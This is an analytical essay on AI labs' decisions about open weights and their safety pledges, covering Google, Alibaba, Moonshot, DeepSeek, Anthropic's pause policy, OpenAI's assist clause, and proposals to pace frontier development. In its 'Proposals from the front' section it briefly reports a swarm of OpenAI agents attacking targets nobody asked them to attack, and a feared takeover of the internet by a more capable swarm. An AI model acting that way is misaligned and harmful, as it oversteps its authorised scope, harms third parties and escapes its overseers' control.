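Google published the transformer design in 2017 and released the weights of BERT in 2018, when it was the richest and probably the strongest AI developer. It became more secretive after OpenAI embarrassed it by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had told staff that February to share papers only after turning the work into products, and had said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

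If the position explanation is right, a developer that has just lost its lead should have less to protect. Google concluded that it had more to protect, because it thought it had lost the lead by publishing. Google clearly trailed in users, but how far behind it really was is arguable, since it had strong unreleased models. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. Google's Gemini models were at or near the frontier by then, so this later restriction fits the position explanation better.

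Since February 2024 Google has also released the weights of its Gemma models, which are smaller than its flagship models and draw on the same research. It presented them as a way to help developers build AI responsibly, and its cloud business can earn money from people who run them. Google has kept Gemini closed and Gemma open both when it was catching up and when it was among the leaders.

Alibaba similarly opens some models and keeps others closed, but it has changed which ones it opens. Its Max models have usually been closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through paid access. Qwen3.8-Max, in August 2026, was the first Max model with public weights, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). On 16 November, Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported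 that the new flagship would stay closed, unlike earlier ones. That contrast makes the change sound larger than it was, because Alibaba was returning to its usual practice after one exception.

Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 tests that Alibaba published. On one programming test it scored 48.5, against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, the model family whose weights Moonshot had just released. A company with so small a lead over free models should find it hard to charge for access, so it should lose little by releasing its weights. Similarly, Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, while an open model that Alibaba had released two months earlier scored 145.8, though the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max's score is almost 20 points wide.

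Alibaba's launch announcement promised to open smaller Qwen4 models but gave no reason for withholding the weights of this one. The company may have withheld them because other cloud companies could otherwise offer the same cheap model and take its customers. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the previous flagship to $1.67.

In August, Alibaba planned to claim a share of revenue from large users of Qwen3.8-Max, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), a Chinese article citing Reuters. Three months later it withheld the next model altogether. Its AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Alibaba therefore had more sales to protect, even though it was not ahead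 of other developers.

Danger is a weaker explanation. Alibaba removed training data aimed at attack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But Moonshot also removed hacking data from its model's training data, and then published the weights.

### Staying open on the way up

DeepSeek came closest to making a firm promise. In July 2024, six months before R1 made the company famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek would not switch to closed models. He said that closed models give a company only a temporary advantage and that openness was more a matter of culture than of business.

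DeepSeek then became more open. Epoch AI classes the weights of DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) as restricted in use, but those of the updated R1 (May 2025) and V3.2 (December 2025) as unrestricted. The position explanation predicts the opposite for a rising developer. The case is a limited test, however, because DeepSeek never overtook the closed leaders. Liang's hedge fund had also paid for the research, so DeepSeek could afford to ignore sales that Mistral needed.

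Moonshot is harder to explain by either position or capital, because it depends on its models for revenue. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on one leading index when it launched on 23 October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot had promised to publish the weights on 4 November and did so that day, although a developer that closes as it rises would have had good reason to withhold them.

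Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as "Advancing Open Intelligence", but the company also had a practical reason to be open. Three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that public weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. But under K3's licence, a company that sells the model as a service and makes more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which can take up to 30%.

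A lab that lacks chips therefore loses fewer sales by releasing a model openly, because it couldn't have served every customer anyway. In the earlier release example, scarce chips reduce the lost sales (S), and the licence recovers part of what remains. If Moonshot obtained enough chips to serve everyone, it would have weaker reasons for openness, and its choice would be better evidence of its values.

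Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data as a precaution before it released the weights. But open models can already do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If total danger determined release policy, we would expect some of these developers to have closed their models by now.

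### Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has never released the weights of a Claude model and never pledged to. In March 2023 it said it shared its safety research but generally didn't publish research that would make AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it to the public at first.

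Anthropic was then a small company with no product on sale. By December 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in Raschka's comparison. Its policy on weights had not changed, despite the large change in its competitive position.

Anthropic kept Claude's weights closed before it knew whether it would lead, which is good evidence against the idea that leading labs are closed because they became leaders. It is much weaker evidence of principle, since Anthropic depends on selling access to Claude and has no advertising or shopping business to support it, so releasing the weights would have been expensive throughout. Its early decision to delay Claude is stronger evidence of principle, because caution cost it money in that case.

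### Disclosure beyond weights

A company can publish its weights and say very little about how it made them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on 100 questions about matters such as training data, computing, risks and how people use the model. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the questions also changed. These are the scores of the companies discussed here, with IBM for comparison:

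| Company | Score out of 100 | Flagship weights in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed |
| Google | 41 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Varied |
| Mistral | 18 | Varied |
| xAI | 14 | Closed |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed more than DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba or Mistral, so the trailing developers were less open by this measure. A year earlier, Meta had scored 60 and Mistral 55. Meta's score then fell by almost half while it lost ground to other developers but continued to release its model weights.

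The comparison is a little unfair to open developers because some questions concern how people use a model after release, and a company that runs its own model can answer those more easily than one whose users download it. But that doesn't excuse silence about training data. IBM is far from the frontier, and disclosure helps its sales because it sells software and consulting to businesses that want to know what they are buying. Outsiders need one kind of openness to understand a model and another to run it, and developers don't supply the two together.

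### Who gains from open releases?

If leading developers lose when a trailing one gives its model away, investors might be expected to notice. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* looks at how financial markets moved around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It mostly analyzes yields on US government bonds, the annual return investors get for lending to the government.

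The study measured how far bond yields departed from their usual trend between 15 trading days before each release and 15 days after. Because releases often came close together, it estimated the effects of open and closed ones jointly. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, a statistically significant difference of 27 to 30 basis points. When the study combined all releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

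The difference held up in several checks, including a comparison with 5,000 random divisions of the same release dates. The rise around open releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones. Neither a model's score nor its distance from the frontier explained the pattern, and among open models, the results did not clearly differ between Chinese and other developers.

This result is hard to interpret. Open models might lead more companies to borrow and invest, which would push yields up. Investors might also expect faster growth, or greater risks, from open AI. The result assumes that labs' release dates don't coincide with other financial news, and it rests on only 47 events.

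Share prices would be better evidence of who gains and loses, but the results are too noisy to use. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases, and many of the estimates were not statistically significant. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, but a single day is not enough to establish a pattern.

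The study cites two papers that found open models cost 70 to 90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. Customers clearly gain from the lower prices. The market data can't show whether the developer that gave the model away also gains, because that depends on its other business.

### Why the best models are closed

The position explanation concerns how one company's openness changes as its position changes, but the ranking at the start of September compares different companies at one moment. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had closed models ahead of the best open one. Anthropic had been closed from the start. Google had restricted its research after OpenAI overtook it with ChatGPT, and Meta had kept its newest model closed while three rivals were ahead. Only OpenAI had kept an important model, GPT-3, closed while it was clearly in front,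 and it had announced that it would publish less when it was still behind.

The same ranking could arise even if no lab changed its policy, because closed labs can fund larger models with the revenue from selling access. Interconnects describes how their lead can last, since the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models are always catching up.

There are also very few cases to compare. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, so a policy change at one of them would alter the pattern. A comparison of today's prominent labs also misses companies that failed, such as the Chinese start-up 01.AI. It gave away its early Yi models but sold the larger Yi-Large only through paid access from May 2024, even though it was behind other labs. Within a year, it gave up training the largest models.

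Most of the trailing developers whose flagship models are open are Chinese, and three other factors would make them more open even if they were level with OpenAI. China's State Council called for support for open-source AI in August 2025. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy, which makes it harder for them to serve customers themselves. Foreign businesses may also be unwilling to send data to a Chinese company but willing to run its model on their own computers.

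Some of these differences don't exist between Alibaba and Moonshot, which are both Chinese, both face the export controls, and both removed hacking material from their latest models. In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of a model that was close to the frontier. Twelve days later Alibaba withheld a model that trailed Moonshot's on several tests. Based on their competitive positions, Moonshot would have been expected to withhold its model and Alibaba to publish. The clearest remaining difference is that Alibaba can sell its model through its large cloud business, while Moonshot had been turning customers away.

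## Promises to cooperate or hold back, at OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Promises to help a rival, or to stop work until it is safe to continue, become hard to keep at different points in a race than promises of openness do. They are therefore a different test of the explanation based on a lab's position in the race.

| Promise | Maker's position at the time | What happened later | Stated reason |
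|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safe project that nears AGI first (2018) | Behind Google | Absent from its 2026 principles, though the Charter stayed online | None |
| Google won't build AI for weapons (2018) | Probably the strongest developer | Google removed it in February 2025 | Global competition, and a wish for democracies to lead |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind (2023) | Behind OpenAI | Anthropic replaced it with a weaker promise in February 2026 | Pausing alone would help less careful rivals |
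| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Leader | It began working with them within about two months | Outsiders can check its other promises |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to build its successors (November 2026) | Leader | Too recent to judge | Slowing AI that improves itself |

### Reading the assist clause

OpenAI hoped the assist clause would prevent "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI, so under the Charter it didn't need to build AGI first.

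In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lab could lower the risk of disaster by stepping aside. Suppose every lab knows the others' capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second lab and 0.6 ahead of the third. The leader then accepts a 90% chance of disaster. If the second lab withdraws, the chance falls to 40%. But if the third lab is only 0.15 behind the leader, the withdrawal reduces the chance only to 85%, so stepping aside does little good when other labs are also close to the leader.

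The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or name anyone to judge whether a project qualifies. In 2018 Google was the favourite to build AGI first, and OpenAI's founders had wanted someone other than Google to do it. OpenAI could therefore expect never to have to help the rival most likely to beat it. The promise to help became more awkward once Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded developer, became a competitor.

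Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic qualifies as such a competitor and that OpenAI should give up the race. Not everyone who worries about AI safety would agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard of safety that Anthropic hopes to set "still woefully inadequate".

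The trigger is also hard to apply. The better-than-even chance within two years was only an example, and success means building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can measure a rival's chance of doing that. If two labs each have a 60% chance within two years, both are close to success, and the clause doesn't specify which should step aside.

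In practice, OpenAI would decide whether its pledge to stop competing with a rival and help it applied. It could have named an outside judge, as it did in October 2025, when it agreed with Microsoft that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, because money depended on the answer. The Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would also have to agree, and a lab that is winning may not want a competitor's help. Competition law could also hinder a deal in which one company stops competing with another.

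OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival in November 2023. Reuters reported that just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger, which Anthropic declined. However, the board was trying to rescue a company in crisis, and Anthropic was not on the verge of building AGI.

### The price of stepping aside

OpenAI gives up nothing under the assist clause while it leads. Once a qualifying rival is ahead, what OpenAI loses by assisting depends on each lab's chance of winning. Suppose the first lab to build AGI gets 100 and a lab that steps aside to assist gets 10. If the rival has a 55% chance of winning and OpenAI has 45%, OpenAI gives up an expected 45 in return for 10, and loses 35. If the rival has a 90% chance and OpenAI has 10%, OpenAI gives up an expected 10 in return for 10, and loses nothing.

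If a better-than-even chance of success roughly means a better-than-even chance of winning, then under its Charter OpenAI would step aside when the rival is only just ahead, which is when doing so would most hurt its own interests. In the race model, stepping aside can also do the most good then, because narrow leads are the dangerous ones.

OpenAI cited the clause while it was in the lead. In February 2023, three months after the company launched ChatGPT, *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause as part of a structure designed to give OpenAI good incentives. The structure also included a cap on investors' returns, which was meant to stop the company from taking catastrophic risks for unlimited profit. OpenAI abolished the cap when it reorganised in October 2025.

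### What replaced the clause in 2026

Altman's principles of April 2026 omit the Charter's assist clause. Euronews (2026) reported the omission as a decision by OpenAI to no longer step aside. But the Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June. OpenAI had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it, and outsiders could not tell whether it still applied.

In the new text, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the assist clause, this isn't limited to projects that share OpenAI's values. But it is a forecast with no stated trigger, and although OpenAI might slow down along with everyone else, it would not stop its own development to let another project lead.

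OpenAI hasn't explained the omission, though its leaders have said things that could justify it. Earlier that April, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was "for no one to have the ring". If that is right, helping even a careful project win is a mistake. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had seen competition in the last stage of AGI development as the main danger.

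The timing is also convenient, because in April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had models of similar ability. A rival might soon have moved narrowly ahead, which is when following the clause would mean giving up the most. By September the media scholar Dave Karpf had written that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

A lab that drops pledges when it takes the lead would not have behaved this way, because the assist clause places no burden on a leader, but a lab that drops pledges when they are about to become a burden might have. No public document shows that OpenAI's leaders were thinking this way. The capital explanation also fits, since investors who had put in tens of billions of dollars would not want the company to stop competing just as the payoff came within reach.

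### Anthropic and the frontier

In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had held Claude back and begun releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company intended to follow the frontier without advancing it.

Several people who spoke with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, later said they had understood this to be a lasting policy. Some of them felt misled when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and reported that it beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Anthropic had never published such a promise, and it had told investors something quite different. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic claimed in its 2023 pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

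This episode fits the position explanation well. It was easy for Anthropic not to push the frontier when it couldn't yet do so, and the policy ended about as soon as it could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now defends being in front. He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better from the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that the strategy also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and that by Amodei's own account it would still work to some extent from second place.

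### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. The only exception to the pause was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

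Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It said it might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, since doing so would add little to the risk. It promised that if it did, it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act.

For a while Anthropic followed the policy as written. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. This was a modest sacrifice because the safeguards were ready.

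In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense while competitors were racing ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic instead promised to report regularly on risk and to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was in the lead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

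The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals and some of them were less careful. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause at the only point when such a promise is tested, when it was near the front, its models were approaching the higher danger levels, and the safeguards for those levels were becoming very hard to build.

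However, the new condition doesn't suit a self-interested leader, because it obliges Anthropic to slow down only when it is ahead. This follows from the reasoning about competitors, since a leader can pause without letting someone less careful set the pace. Anthropic itself judges both whether it leads and whether the danger is significant enough.

Google had given a similar reason a year earlier, in February 2025, when it removed a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It had made the pledge after thousands of its employees protested against a military contract. In removing it, Google cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Google was probably the strongest developer when it made the pledge and was recovering from the setback of ChatGPT's release when it dropped it, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

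Days after loosening a restraint in its safety policy because of its competitors, Anthropic kept its limits on military use, even though competitors could exploit them. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Because the refusal was expensive, it is some of the best evidence from any lab that principle can lead a company to hold back.

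### Proposals from the front

In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI was doing more of the work of building the next AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

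He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. These later steps depend on other companies and governments agreeing. Altman and Musk responded favourably, but White found mixed reactions among policymakers in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

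Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

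Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on labs to keep up in the race and satisfy their investors. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the safeguards weren't ready.

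Within nine months of giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a major training run without being obliged to. This is roughly what one would expect under the revised policy if Anthropic were in the lead. The delay also shows that a lab can drop a promise without changing its conduct, although outsiders can rely on that conduct only as long as Anthropic chooses to continue it.

On the day Anthropic announced its waiting period, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and called for proof of sufficient safeguards before labs passed each capability threshold. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than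 give up human control, and added, "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make."

The wording is open to broad interpretation. Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did suggest a measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

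Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures, which labs rarely share, and offered to collaborate. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, doesn't affect loss. A limit on loss would therefore push labs to do more reinforcement learning, and their models could keep improving without crossing the limit.

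### Who gains from limits on everyone

Critics suspect that leading labs want rules because the rules would keep them ahead. Audits and risk assessments are a small expense for a company the size of Anthropic but could be a serious one for a start-up. Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Labs would need legal permission to agree on a slower pace, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

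In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that Amodei's concern may be genuine but can't be aligned with his interests. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not "to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that these supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank.

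Whether a limit favours the leader depends on the kind of limit. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop first and its rivals catch up. A waiting period lets the leader keep its existing lead, but reduces the advantage of being faster. If the leader needs 100 days to build each generation of models and its rival needs 130, the leader pulls ahead by about 0.84 of a generation over a year. Adding a 75-day wait to each generation for both labs reduces that gain to about 0.31.

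Anthropic, with the best public model, proposed the kind of limit that preserves a lead, while OpenAI, slightly behind, proposed one that would tend to erase a lead. Each proposal suits the lab's position, but that can't fully explain the proposals, because Anthropic would also give up much of its advantage in speed and OpenAI would also limit its own ability to go further. OpenAI could even be closer to a limit on loss than Anthropic, since the labs may rank differently by loss than by finished model.

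Anthropic's own actions are better evidence than what it wants others to do. It delayed a training run by six weeks with no assurance that anyone would follow. CA23 (2026) argues in a critical essay, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, that the company plans to build a lead and then use it for safety research, but that the lead will probably be less than a month. If the lead is that small, six weeks is a real sacrifice. However, security work also has commercial value, and a company that has just gone public has reasons to avoid an embarrassing failure. A 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommended.

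The details of the proposed law are also mixed evidence on whether Anthropic wants protection from regulation. A company that did would want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In November Amodei opposed both, writing that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. But an Anthropic draft bill that had leaked earlier would have overridden much state law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and at other times disappoints.

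If the proposals are mainly an attempt to stay ahead, they haven't achieved much so far. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down AI development is hard to interpret. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones available then. He favours a slowdown now that models are strong enough for that research. Since 2023, Anthropic's models have become more dangerous and the company has gone from trailing to leading, so either change could explain his new view. If Anthropic falls behind and he still wants to slow down, the increased danger will look like a much more plausible reason.

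### Promises that depend on rivals

Many of the newer promises apply only if rivals behave in a certain way. In April 2025 OpenAI, then at the frontier, updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

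These terms are better than a simple right to copy the worst competitor, but they still rely on reasoning about marginal risk, which can weaken safeguards across the industry. Once one lab drops a safeguard, a second adds little risk by weakening its own, and a third can then make the same calculation. If every lab promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that lab largely determines how safe they all are.

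A conditional promise limits how much a lab can lose by keeping it, so the lab has less reason to break it. Suppose a lab that holds back a dangerous model loses 5 if its rivals also hold back, and 40 if they don't, because they take its customers. A lab that promises to hold back whatever its rivals do could lose 40. If it promises to hold back only while they do, it never has to lose more than 5, and it can follow a rival that stops holding back without breaking its promise. Investors and boards will accept a conditional promise much more readily.

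But a conditional promise lapses when it is most needed. Labs in a race get careless because each fears that another won't wait, and that is also when a conditional promise gives way. Suppose five labs each promise unconditionally to hold back, and each has a 10% chance of breaking its promise. On average, 4.5 of them hold back. If instead all the promises lapse as soon as one lab breaks its own, there is a 59% chance that all five hold back and a 41% chance that none do, so the average falls to about 3.

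Conditional promises can make up for this by deterring labs from cheating first. A lab that breaks an unconditional promise can get ahead while the others wait, but if the promises are conditional, it knows that the others will follow and that it will soon lose its advantage. If this reduced each lab's chance of breaking its promise from 10% to 2%, all five would hold back about 90% of the time, and the average would return to 4.5. The restrained equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on the same kind of expectation, and the students who agreed to split their tokens equally mostly kept the agreement when they thought the others would.

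Deterrence works only between labs that can see what the others are doing. A lab may wrongly suspect a rival of racing and start to race itself, as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. It may also use such a suspicion as an excuse to race. A promise that takes effect only once every lab has agreed offers no protection before then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power, but Anthropic would expect these numbers to change if there were coordination on pacing.

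Embedded evaluators are meant to let outsiders see what a lab is doing, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab would do this whether it wanted to slow the race or win it. Either way, a rival deciding whether Anthropic had slowed down would have to trust METR's conclusions.
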